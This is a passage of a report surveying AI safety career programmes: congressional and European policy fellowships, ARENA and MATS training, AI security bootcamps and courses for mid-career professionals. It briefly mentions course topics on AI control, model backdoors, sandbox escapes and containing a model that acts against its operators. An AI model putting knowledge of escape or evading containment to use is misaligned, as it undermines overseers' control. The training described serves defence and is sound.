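An engineer with five years' experience could qualify for either Horizon or TechCongress and do much the same work in a senator's office, but Horizon would pay two-thirds more in 2027. Horizon also adds $17,000 for benefits, whereas TechCongress pays up to $425 a month towards health insurance. The Rapid Response Fellowship pays far more than either, with salaries from $170,000 and senior salaries from $250,000.

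Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that a fellowship shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Horizon fellows earned $105,000 at the time, and the 2027 rate is $130,000, about 24% higher. Inflation explains some of the increase, and better pay makes it easier for people to leave technology companies. But fellows may then have to take a large pay cut to stay in Congress, and the programme's purpose is to keep people in public service.

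### Talos

Talos Network does similar work in Europe. Its appeal for donations before the 2026 programme describes an eight-week reading group with weekly guest speakers, followed by a one-week summit in Brussels. Past guests include European Commission and Parliament officials, think-tank directors and policy staff from AI companies. Talos then matches its "top fellows" with paid six-month placements. It trains about 50 people a year. The spring 2025 round that Mason-Williams attended had 20 participants.

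Fellows at Talos can't count on a placement, whereas fellows at Horizon and TechCongress nearly can. Talos fellows who aren't placed get only a short course and a week of introductions.

Talos placements are also less likely to be in government. Of the 13 hosts named in the appeal, 12 are think tanks or other nonprofits, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the other is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Talos alumni work in public bodies, including the European Commission's AI Office, but most placements seem to lead to such jobs indirectly.

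### What a placement teaches that a paper does not

Many policy fellowships are built around a research project rather than a job placement. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, for example, fellows spend three months in Washington on a research project of their choice, guided by an expert. They also meet people who work in policy, but nobody in government is expecting their research.

TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions among a fellow's duties, all of which would be difficult to learn outside Congress. Someone writing a paper can pick a question they are able to answer and work on it for weeks, but a congressional aide has to work on whatever the member asks that morning. The aide has to find out which committee is responsible for the subject, who else needs to agree and how soon the answer will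 be useless. Sometimes the aide has to recommend the second-best policy because the best one can't get enough votes.

Placements also teach people how little one aide can change. TechCongress warns fellows that they will rarely get a law passed during their year. It considers them successful if they learn a lot and know where they want to work next.

Writing a paper requires understanding one subject thoroughly, and any future employer can read the result. By contrast, few people outside a senator's office see the memos its aides write, and the letters they draft go out under the senator's name. So a think tank that wants a specialist on computer chips might reasonably prefer someone who has written a good paper, while a senator's office would probably prefer someone who has already worked in another senator's office for a year.

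The two kinds of fellowship overlap at think tanks. Talos fellows often write papers during their placements, and Horizon can place its junior fellows only at think tanks. Fellows at think tanks learn how a policy organisation works, but they may have as little contact with lawmaking as a GovAI fellow does.

The Longitude DC Intensive, which came out of a project at the Generator Residency, is a much shorter route. It brings 15 technical professionals to Washington for eight days, which is shorter than the TechCongress orientation and too short for a supervisor to learn much about a person. Its main use is probably to help engineers decide, before they leave their jobs, whether they want to give up a year or more for a placement.

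### The dispute over donors

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of Horizon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics in the article feared that the fellows and their allies would make lawmakers focus on long-term dangers from AI and neglect immediate rules that would restrict technology companies, which could benefit the leading AI companies. Some of those companies had ties to the same network.

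Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, notes that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to help him with AI legislation. Each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI models. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

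Lazzaro also went too far in describing the influence as covert. Open Philanthropy started the programme under its own name, advertised for applicants in its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, and lists a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort on its website (Open Philanthropy (2022)). Senate offices also have to file public forms naming the sponsoring organisation, but someone who looked one up might find Horizon's name and learn nothing about its donors.

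Zwetsloot replied to the criticism the following month, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy interview. He said that Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship but left him to run it independently, and had always planned to become one of several funders. He said Horizon took no positions on policy, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and would refuse money from anyone who seemed to want a particular policy outcome. On fellows from AI companies, he said that some former employees were quite critical of the companies.

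This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, and neither Bordelon's opening nor Lazzaro's summary gives an example of a donor doing so. It is a weaker answer to the worry about which experts Congress gets. An office with a free AI specialist will probably do more about AI than it otherwise would. A donor can affect what lawmakers spend time on by paying for specialists in some subjects and not others, without instructing anyone.

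The same is true of older, uncontroversial fellowships. The American Political Science Association says its congressional fellowship includes health professionals sponsored by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Congress has long accepted this sort of influence because it wants the expertise. Horizon's case is more contentious partly because AI policy was still unsettled in 2023, and a dozen well-placed people could influence it more than they could health policy.

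The House's rule about sponsors is harder to apply to a foundation that wants governments to take AI risks seriously than to a pharmaceutical company, which makes money from some laws and loses it from others. The foundation makes no money if governments do take the risks seriously, so it isn't clear what would count as a benefit to it. Lazzaro attributed the fellows' legal position in Congress to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the House and Senate ethics rules set the conditions for congressional offices.

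### What has happened since

Two years later, criticism came from another direction in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which focused on export controls. These limit sales of advanced chips to China, and many effective altruists support them. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it.

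Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. His description fits poorly with people who may have worked on a bill to restrict sales by chipmakers such as Nvidia. The two articles can't both be right about whom the fellows serve, unless different fellows serve different interests. That is quite possible, since a source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

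Horizon repeated that its donors and fellows have a range of political views and that the hosts direct the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme isn't partisan. Fellows have worked on policies their largest funder's network favours, but the evidence doesn't show that their hosts would have acted differently without them. Many national security conservatives already wanted export controls.

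Horizon is still closely tied to its first funder. It had other donors by 2023, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million that year. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so the money was probably meant to last several years.

TechCongress has a stricter policy. It says in a job-board description of the fellowship that it accepts no corporate money and that no funder supplies more than 20% of its budget. Its fellows also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which covers the finances of their partners and dependants. A programme with a 20% limit can survive losing any one funder, though five like-minded foundations could still supply its whole budget. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by adopting a similar limit, but it would have to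 find several large new donors or shrink.

The controversy doesn't seem to have deterred hosts. Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest. That year, Senator Mike Rounds, one of the three senators in the Politico story, took a TechCongress fellow to work on AI and other new technologies.

### When a placement leads nowhere

Political change can remove the job a fellow hoped to get. The Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes mass layoffs and the destruction of whole federal agencies in the first year of the second Trump administration. An agency that isn't allowed to hire may still be able to host a fellow, because somebody else pays the salary. But when the year ends, it can give the fellow good references but not a job. Horizon fellows who get a second term can spend it at a think tank or in Congress while they wait for agencies to hire again, which gives them a considerable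 advantage over fellows in a programme tied to one employer.

Elections cause similar trouble in Congress. TechCongress's early-career fellows for 2026 were due to finish in October, just before the midterm elections, when nobody knew which offices would still exist in January. Senior fellows stay until December and can extend for a month. By then, departing members are closing their offices, but new members are hiring staff. TechCongress discusses the job search with its fellows halfway through the fellowship and later gives them sessions with a career coach.

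Lacking a security clearance can also limit where a fellow is placed. TechCongress doesn't require one, but warns that committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to host a fellow without one. Someone who wants to work on military uses of AI may therefore be unable to get a placement in the office most useful to them.

Another danger is that a host wants free labour and never intends to hire. TechCongress tries to prevent this by not sending fellows to the same office in consecutive years, on the principle that fellows shouldn't replace paid staff. Talos, by contrast, is proud that many of its partners have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022, and says these partners see the fellowship as their best way to find full-time staff. The same think tank could be using fellows both as free labour and as a way to recruit. Applicants should ask a host how many of its previous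 fellows it has hired.

Even a well-meaning host may put off creating a permanent post if a nonprofit keeps supplying specialists. Zwetsloot has acknowledged that fellowships can't solve the government's shortage by themselves, because they are too small and the government needs permanent staff with this expertise.

Dependence on one funder can rule out some placements. Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, and Talos says that some European institutions hesitate to accept staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor, or have rules against it. It therefore asked other donors for €200,000, enough for ten six-month placements in government. Talos listed the effect of its funding source as an uncertainty, with early evidence suggesting that the source matters to European institutions, though not for every role.

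The new €200,000 would pay for a type of placement that Talos has found hard to arrange, but it wouldn't make the organisation much more financially secure. It would cover only 8% of the €2.5 million that Talos planned to spend in 2026, about 80% of which Talos expected to get from previous donors. Talos would still have to cut most of its placements if Coefficient Giving stopped paying for them.

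## Training for engineers and security staff

A software engineer can learn most of the trade at any technology company, but an ordinary employer is less likely to teach how AI models work inside, how to test them for dangerous abilities, or how to protect them from a foreign intelligence service. Technical programmes in AI safety teach some of this, but mostly to people who want to do research.

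### Where engineering meets research

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs engineers on several teams. According to the institute, those on the Core Technology team build "sandboxes", sealed-off environments where a model can write and run code during a test without affecting anything else. They also design computing set-ups for individual research projects. According to UK AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, the team that studies chemical and biological misuse is setting up a small engineering group to maintain the tools its researchers share. Security engineers add digital signatures to software so colleagues can tell whether anyone has altered it, manage passwords and encryption keys, and rehearse what to do after a break-in.

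These engineers can affect research results, even though they don't usually choose the questions. For example, someone who builds a sandbox decides which tools the model has during the test, and a model with poor tools may look less dangerous than it is.

Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often engineering jobs also require research skills. Zurek analysed AI safety and security posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, using the job board's own skill tags. Of the 758 posts tagged software engineering, 362 (48%) were also tagged research. At UK AISI, 45 of the 71 software engineering posts were. The tags cover only a job's most important skills, so some of the other engineers probably need to know something about research too.

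MATS Research found two kinds of technical safety job at the leading AI companies. Researchers try out new safety methods, and implementation engineers build those methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn implementation work outside these companies, which fill most implementation jobs with engineers they already employ. A fellowship is therefore a poor way to prepare for these jobs, and joining the company as an ordinary engineer is probably better.

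### ARENA week by week

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) was always meant for research engineers, who write the code for experiments and often help to design them. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026 at LISA in London and expected about 30 participants. Earlier cohorts have been close to that size, with 33 people in the fourth round and 29 in the seventh, in January 2026.

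ARENA participants need to write Python well and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Before the course, they do about eight hours of reading and exercises. The programme pays for travel, visas, housing and meals but offers no stipend, so an engineer with a job has to use a lot of holiday or go without pay.

On most days, participants work through programming exercises in pairs, and teaching assistants help when they get stuck. In the January round, participants filled in a two-minute feedback form each evening, and an algorithm used their answers to pair them with people they worked well with. Some later exercises are optional, so participants can follow their own interests.

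The table shows the five weeks of the latest round and how useful each seems for an engineer who won't be doing research. The last column comes from ARENA's survey of the January participants, who took a slightly older version of the course and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material on their own.

| Week | Content | Use to an engineer outside research | Time to learn it alone |
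|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Training neural networks with PyTorch, a standard software library; good coding practice | High for anyone new to AI | 1.6 weeks |
| 1 | Building a small language model, then studying what happens inside it | High for the first part, low for most of the second | 3.2 weeks |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Mainly for people who will run training | 3.0 weeks |
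| 3 | Building tests of AI models and agents; an introduction to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against you | High | 1.6 weeks |
| 4 | A one-week project, usually reproducing a research paper | Depends on the project | Not estimated |

The third week is closest to the work of an engineer at UK AISI. Participants write a multiple-choice test and run it on current models using the institute's Inspect software. They then build agents and test what the agents can do. This teaches participants to use Inspect, but the Core Technology team has to maintain it for everyone else. That also requires knowing how to change a large program without breaking other people's work.

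Much of the first week is about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In one exercise, participants trace how a small model identifies which person in a sentence is receiving something. A researcher can apply the same method to other questions, but someone who keeps the servers running will probably never need it. The exception is linear probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, which an engineer might use to monitor a model for signs of misuse.

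Interpretability was also the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 January participants, while four chose the week on testing. So the course probably attracts people more interested in research than infrastructure, even though seven of the 29 had worked as software engineers for more than a year.

ARENA expanded its materials considerably after that round. Most of the additions are for researchers, including five sets of exercises, each taking a day or two, on subjects such as why models misbehave and how to interpret their reasoning. Engineers benefit more from the new exercises on AI control and the case studies of real tests. ARENA hoped to hire someone to work on the curriculum full-time, because techniques can become obsolete within months.

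The curriculum leaves out much of what engineering employers ask for. UK AISI wants people who can write reliable code quickly and maintain complex products, and values experience running systems on cloud services such as Amazon's. Employers told MATS Research that candidates also needed to find their way around large codebases written by other people. They suggested giving fellows access to such a codebase and letting them propose changes for others to review. ARENA's exercises are much smaller and already structured, so participants without professional experience will have to learn these skills elsewhere.

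Engineers who can't take a month off have other choices. Some organisations teach ARENA's material in other places, and TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave a job or family.

### How many jobs ask for security skills

Security has a larger gap between jobs and training. In Zurek's data, 314 of the 645 posts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek (48.7%) had the information security tag, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. Anthropic published 253 of the 645 posts but didn't distort the result much, since 45.5% of its posts had that tag. More than half of all the security posts on the board came from other organisations.

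Security's share of all vacancies at AI companies may be lower than this, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good. These include many security jobs but presumably leave out most sales jobs. Zurek also counted advertisements, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. The data show that security is a large part of the work at AI companies that 80,000 Hours considers important, but they don't measure how hard the posts are to fill.

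*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security. MATS has a Systems Security track, but its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists only four mentors or teams in that track for winter 2027, compared with more than 30 in the Empirical track, which is for experiments on AI models.

Whether more programmes would help depends partly on how AI changes security work. In the same article, Zurek wondered how the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model would affect demand and asked for a good forecast. Models that find flaws could easily replace some of the people who look for them, while creating more work for the people who fix them. A course that teaches only how to break into systems therefore seems riskier than one that also teaches how to design and defend them.

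### Security training in 2025 and 2026

MATS's *Systems security* focuses on the chips, data centres and software that advanced AI runs on. It excludes most work on stopping users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers, which can also be called "AI security". Applicants need deep expertise in a subject such as cryptography, operating systems or hardware, while experience with AI is preferred but not required. MATS says fellows in autumn 2026 received $8,000 a month for computing on top of their stipend.

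In one stream, fellows look for ways that information could leak out of a data centre through its graphics chips, power supplies or cooling equipment. Another mentor wants fellows to hack AI systems that companies have already released, to push the companies to fix the underlying problems. Fellows in a third stream study how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement about the use of AI chips. Keri Warr, who manages security engineers at Anthropic, has offered a stream that covers preventing model theft and detecting insider threats, according to MATS's *Keri Warr*.

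The SL5 Task Force runs the stream closest to an ordinary engineering job. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority attack by the most capable governments. The task force planned to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies in 2026. Fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, report on their work daily, and may be able to join company meetings and work beside engineering staff one or more days a week. One MATS fellow, Yoav Tzfati, helped write the first revision of the SL5 standard, in which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues concentrate on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as buildings and hardware.

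By the end of the ten-week programme, a fellow should have produced something concrete and useful to show an employer, such as a security audit, a technical specification or a prototype defence. But only 52 of the 314 security posts at AI companies, about one in six, were also tagged as research. Most of the others probably involve routine work that a short project can't teach, such as managing thousands of employees' access to systems and investigating alerts. People can learn that work at a bank or a large technology company, so MATS doesn't have to teach it, but an AI company won't fill most of its security team from research fellowships.

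Dedicated bootcamps are shorter. The first AI Security Bootcamp, held in London in August 2025, lasted four weeks and covered all expenses. It was for AI safety researchers and engineers who were new to security. Participants started with cryptography and networks, then learned to protect AI infrastructure and attack AI models. Each day began with a lecture or the study of a serious vulnerability, followed by exercises in pairs until dinner. In the last week, participants worked on a project with a mentor, such as reproducing a well-known cyberattack in a controlled environment.

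The second AI Security Bootcamp, unlike the first, was for people with at least five years of hands-on security experience, who needed no knowledge of AI. It offered 10 to 12 places in Singapore from 20 to 26 April 2026. After some preparatory study, participants were to spend the first day working out how someone might attack a particular AI system, and the following days attacking and defending it. The syllabus included backdoors in models, theft of model weights, and escapes from sandboxes. Later days covered the physical security of data centres and ways to contain a model that acts against its operators. Participants usually had to pay for their own travel, but the dates overlapped with one large security conference and came just before another, so some would already be in Singapore.

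AI Security Forum, a nonprofit project, designed its *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* for people with no security background. Each day covers one weakness and one defence, and usually begins with a famous break-in that the defence might have prevented. On one day, participants study the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, then spend the rest of the day building a system that checks every access attempt, even from inside the network. The course is free and lasts two to six weeks. It could also suit a grantmaker or policy specialist who needs to judge security proposals, if they are comfortable with some programming.

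The Heron AI Security Fellowship lets experienced security professionals keep their jobs while they take part. A listing on the Effective Altruism website, *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, describes four months of remote work in small teams, for 8 to 30 hours a week. Applications closed in December 2025. Fellows received $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they completed, which is not much for an experienced security engineer. Heron ran the fellowship with Apart Research and asked applicants to rank three projects. Like MATS, it expected teams to produce something they could publish or share, such as a paper or software.

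Universities have also started to offer training. The University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* advertised an eight-week research bootcamp for summer 2026, with a £3,000 fee and some scholarships. An engineer who mainly wants a job in the field would have little reason to choose it over a free course that pays for housing.

### Learning on the job

UK AISI also trains engineers after hiring them. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role, which had an application deadline in July 2026, was for a good software engineer interested in security, not necessarily a specialist. The new engineer would spend at least a year securing the institute's own platform, with a mentor, a learning budget and five days off for professional development. The Core Technology team hires people from junior to senior level and promises them coaching from their manager and technical leads.

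Unlike a bootcamp, a job at the institute pays a salary, usually between £65,000 and £145,000, and the engineer learns by working on systems that other people depend on. But it is much harder to get. Even junior applicants must already write production-quality code, and the security post required a clearance for which people should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Zurek found 71 software engineering posts at UK AISI over three years, or about 24 a year. An advertisement can't show how much mentoring a new engineer gets, so applicants should ask who would review their work and how often.

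### What coding agents change for beginners

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that the way they worked had completely changed within three years, and that they were moving towards agents that write entire features on their own. Experienced engineers benefited most because they could tell when an agent's code was badly designed. Beginners therefore have to learn to judge code much earlier in their careers, with less practice at writing it.

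Employers outside AI safety have noticed a related problem. *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 591 engineering leaders by LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering managers. According to LeadDev's summary, 42% thought relying too much on AI tools was already making engineers worse at finding faults without them, though this is their opinion rather than a measure of engineers' ability. In another LeadDev chart, on how AI was most affecting employers' approach to engineering talent, 49% of respondents chose training existing engineers to work with AI, and only 4% chose supporting the development of juniors. Respondents apparently had to choose one answer, so more than 4% may be helping juniors, but few consider it their main response.

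Finding faults is especially important when testing AI models. Suppose an agent writes a test of whether a model can break into a computer, but a mistake in the sandbox stops the model's commands from running. The model fails every task, so it looks harmless. An engineer who checks only that the program finishes and prints a score won't notice the mistake, but one who reads the test logs probably will.

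ARENA's exercises are still a good way to learn this, as long as participants do the work themselves. An agent could now complete many of them in minutes, but people who have never built a test will struggle to see why an agent's version is wrong. A course could also give participants faulty tests written by agents and ask them to find the mistakes. ARENA's announcement for autumn 2026 still included "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning", so that part of the syllabus, or at least its description, needs updating.

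In a 2026 job advertisement for security staff, UK AISI asked for people who have a sense of good and bad ways to write Python and who enjoy finding out how systems break. Both qualities were useful before coding agents existed, but they matter more when an engineer spends much of the day checking code written by other people or by agents. Agents may eventually become good at checking each other's designs too, but until then, a beginner who can explain why code is unsafe has a better chance of being hired than one who can only produce a lot of it.

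### An introduction or a course

Experienced engineers may not need a technical course. They can already do much of the work, so they may only need to understand what the field is trying to do and get to know some of the people in it. The evidence mostly supports this for jobs outside research.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone talented, or someone with one to three years' experience of building a relevant skill, enough context to get a job outside technical research. Respondents also recommended BlueDot most often for learning new skills, while ARENA wasn't among the six programmes mentioned more than once. The list is weak evidence about engineers, since Talos came second and many respondents were presumably thinking about policy.

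UK AISI's requirements for software engineers are more direct evidence. AISI selects engineers for skills such as Python, communication and solving hard problems. Experience of running AI models is an advantage but isn't required.

Participants in ARENA's course valued more than the technical skills they gained. When ARENA asked the January participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 of the 29 mentioned technical skills, 12 personal connections and 12 confidence, with some giving more than one answer. They rated being based at LISA 9.9 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for their enjoyment of the exercises. People tend to give generous ratings on the last day of a course they have enjoyed, but that doesn't explain why they rated being at LISA higher than the exercises.

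The argument fails for research engineers, who make up a large share of the engineers the field wants. They have to understand the experiments they build, and the January participants thought they would have needed about three weeks of self-study to cover each of the weeks on interpretability and reinforcement learning. ARENA therefore saves research engineers a lot of time, but it saves much less for people who want to build tests, since they could learn the material from the week on tests by themselves in about a week and a half.

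Security specialists also need some technical teaching, because ordinary security jobs rarely involve protecting model weights or containing an AI agent. But they don't seem to need much. AI Security Bootcamp planned four weeks to teach security to AI specialists and one week to teach AI security to security specialists. The difference may partly be because working professionals can't easily take a month off, but the shorter course also fits 80,000 Hours' advice that security specialists should start applying immediately.

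An engineer with several years' experience who wants to work on infrastructure or security should therefore probably take a short introductory course, spend a week or two on the relevant technical material, and apply for jobs. ARENA makes more sense for engineers who want to help with experiments. Neither route can replace engineering work experience for someone who has none. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey recommended start-ups as a place to get it, and a year or two at one would teach much of what ARENA leaves out.

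## Courses and workshops for experienced professionals

Much like an experienced engineer, an operations director or lawyer who wants to move into AI safety already has a profession and needs to learn how it can be useful in the field. But a programme like the Generator Residency would mean leaving a job and spending the summer in Berkeley. Free housing there doesn't cover the mortgage at home, and few employers will hold a senior post open for that long. Someone with school-age children may be unable to go even if they could afford it.

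The job search afterwards is risky too. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals* points out that the field is so insular that rejections are correlated. Suppose someone applies for ten jobs with a one-in-ten chance at each. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is about 65%. If they would all make the same decision, it stays at 10%. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had ever made.

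Most of what the field offers them instead is short and free, and much of it is online.

### Courses and advice

Professionals usually start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. The course covers how AI is developing, what could go wrong and what people might do about it. Each session is three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video call with about eight other people and a facilitator. Participants can do one session a day for five days, or one a week for five weeks alongside a job. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people across all its courses.

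Participants can then take a 40-hour course on governance or a 30-hour one on technical safety. BlueDot Impact also has a project-based course with weekly mentoring, but it requires coding. A finance director can therefore learn a great deal about AI risks from BlueDot and still have no work to show an employer.

Career advisers help people decide what to do with this knowledge. Successif concentrates on mid-career and senior professionals. The EA Forum's *Successif* page lists services including mentoring, peer support groups and matching people with opportunities. Successif's advisers usually keep in touch with each person for several months. Its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* reports over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, or about two each. Consultants for Impact does similar work for management consultants. High Impact Professionals also gives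 individual advice, but its main programme is a six-week online accelerator for experienced people. Its *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 359 people took part in the first seven rounds.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, runs a four-day bootcamp. *Make your high-impact career pivot* describes the October 2026 round, which participants could take from Monday to Thursday or over two weekends. On the first day, participants list their achievements and write a main plan, a second plan and a backup. An adviser, a chatbot and other participants comment on them. On the second day, they compare causes and types of job, and on the third they draft a real application or try a small career experiment. By the end of the fourth day, they should have finished something, such as a submitted application. Calls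 take up an hour or two a day, and the rest is independent work.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also offered a version of the bootcamp for operations professionals and leaders of organisations. Applications rose from 713 after the first public launch to 1,818 after the latest, according to CEA's job advertisement *Career Bootcamp Lead* (2026). The bootcamp also covers global development, pandemics and animal welfare, so some participants will sensibly decide to work on something other than AI.

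### A few days in one room

Two Generator residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, set up the Lateral Workshop for people who have finished an introductory course and don't know what to do next. It ran in Berkeley from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 September 2026, so participants needed little time off work. It included talks, small discussions, individual conversations and an evening party for people already working in the field. The organisers wanted speakers to describe their ordinary working days as well as their research. They also planned to explain typical salaries and grants, and to hold online check-ins afterwards to help participants keep up their momentum.

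Applicants had to already know the basics of AI safety and be clearly good at their current job. The organisers think professionals often misjudge which of their skills matter. A specialist's technical knowledge may be of little use in AI safety, while their understanding of how people behave in organisations may be very useful.

The Global Challenges Project has run three-day workshops on AI and biological risks, mainly for students. Attending a 2025 workshop in Oxford cost $35, including meals and accommodation, according to the Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. Donors paid for nearly everything else. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support* (2024) records one grant of $496,000 for the student workshops. Kairos has since taken over the project and is adding workshops for mid-career people. It scheduled a three-day workshop for professionals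 in London for November 2026.

BlueDot Impact tried something similar in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September. *Context Week* describes participants reading primary sources, debating assigned positions, and comparing strategies for dealing with advanced AI. They also wrote memos about their career options and got comments on them. Some participants already worked in AI safety, which gave the newcomers contacts in the field. BlueDot called the week an experiment and no longer runs it.

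| Programme | What it mainly supplies | Length | Group size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's AGI Strategy | Knowledge | 25 hours, online | About 8 per discussion | Free |
| Successif | Advice, some introductions | Several months, online | One person | Free |
| High Impact Professionals' accelerator | A plan, advice | 6 weeks, online | About 50 per round | Free |
| CEA career bootcamp | A plan, feedback on applications | 20–30 hours, online | About 23 per cohort in its first year | Free |
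| Lateral Workshop | Contacts, knowledge of employers | 3 days, Berkeley | Not published | Free, with travel, meals and accommodation |
| Global Challenges Project | Knowledge, contacts, motivation | 3 days, various cities | About 30 | $35 for students in 2025 |
| Context Week | Knowledge, contacts | 4 days, Berkeley | 24 | Not published |

### Trying the work and paying for the time

None of the programmes in the table gives people much chance to try the work. LISA's Saturday studio does, but it has room for only a few people, and they have to be able to get to London.

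People can also pay for their own trial with a grant. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for running a project or testing an idea. These have averaged about $3,200, which might pay for an event or a few weeks of work. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to spend months changing careers. The first 84 totalled $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Coefficient Giving also funds career changes, and gives the example of a management consultant who spends three months exploring options and applying for jobs.

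BlueDot's larger grants only partly solve the problem for someone with a family. Recipients have to work on the transition full-time and can't keep even a part-time job, so they give up their salary before they know whether anyone in the field will hire them. Applicants also need to show they have already started, for example by writing or organising something. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

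### How two people tried to change career

Before Linnik and Ismaili interviewed employers, each had looked for a way into the field. Linnik had set up finance, sales and project management departments at architecture and IT consultancy firms, mostly in former Soviet countries. He paid for his career change himself. Consultants for Impact and High Impact Professionals' accelerator helped him test several career paths. He decided to build on his experience of running organisations instead of retraining.

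That settled his direction, but employers in the field didn't know the companies or the university on his CV, and he lived far from any hub. His experience of small-business finance didn't transfer directly to nonprofits in Britain, the EU or the United States, and having managed people wasn't enough to make him a programme or research manager.

He then spent a month in autumn 2025 looking for volunteer work. He found 14 opportunities where he thought he could make a difference, but organisations had asked for help with only five of them. Three of those five involved building organisations, and all three were project ideas that needed someone to lead them, so he wouldn't have had a manager or colleagues to learn from.

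Linnik also completed AI Safety Collab, an introductory course run by a European network, and skimmed BlueDot's curriculum. He found both very good for organising his knowledge and finding the gaps in it, but neither gave him practical experience. He then applied to four of the roughly six programmes he could find for generalists. By the time one accepted him, he had a fairly concrete proposal for a field-building project. He joined the Sentient Futures Project Incubator, where a mentor encouraged him to find out what the problem was before setting up any fellowships, which led to the interviews.

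Ismaili had led technology teams in data consulting, taught computer science and worked on the later stages of training language models. Jobs in AI safety seemed to be either research or pure operations, and Ismaili wanted something in between. Some jobs at AI companies were closer to that, but location and a lack of contacts were obstacles. With support from High Impact Professionals and BlueDot, Ismaili settled on managing work on AI evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do. Professional advice confirmed that the choice was sensible.

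Ismaili then needed to learn enough technical detail to manage evaluators credibly, while also learning how to run operations and manage people in that setting. No programme seemed to teach both, so Ismaili wrote a private study plan.

The advice seems to have worked, since both came away with a plausible direction. They got stuck at the next step, which was getting practice that an employer would recognise. The announcement of the Lateral Workshop describes the same gap for an operations specialist, whose path is to take a BlueDot course and then "get hired, somehow".

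### Knowledge or introductions

A strategic communications executive with more than 20 years' experience described a similar search in an online discussion in 2026. The executive had become interested in AI safety the previous August and had gone through BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Successif before joining CEA's bootcamp. The executive responded to every vacancy and contact, and at events was often the oldest person and usually the only one without a technical or research background. Several others in the bootcamp cohort were also looking for AI safety jobs, and the executive thought they all had the motivation but lacked access. The executive was asking a bootcamp adviser for introductions to people who had made the same move.

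One of the people behind the Generator Residency replied that organisations do advertise most of their generalist vacancies, but most applicants don't meet the requirements. Whether the executive should take another course depends on which explanation is right. If experienced people mainly lack knowledge, another course should help, and those who have already taken several should be getting interviews. If they mainly lack introductions, a course will help only if it introduces them to employers, and an hour with the right person could help more than 25 hours of reading.

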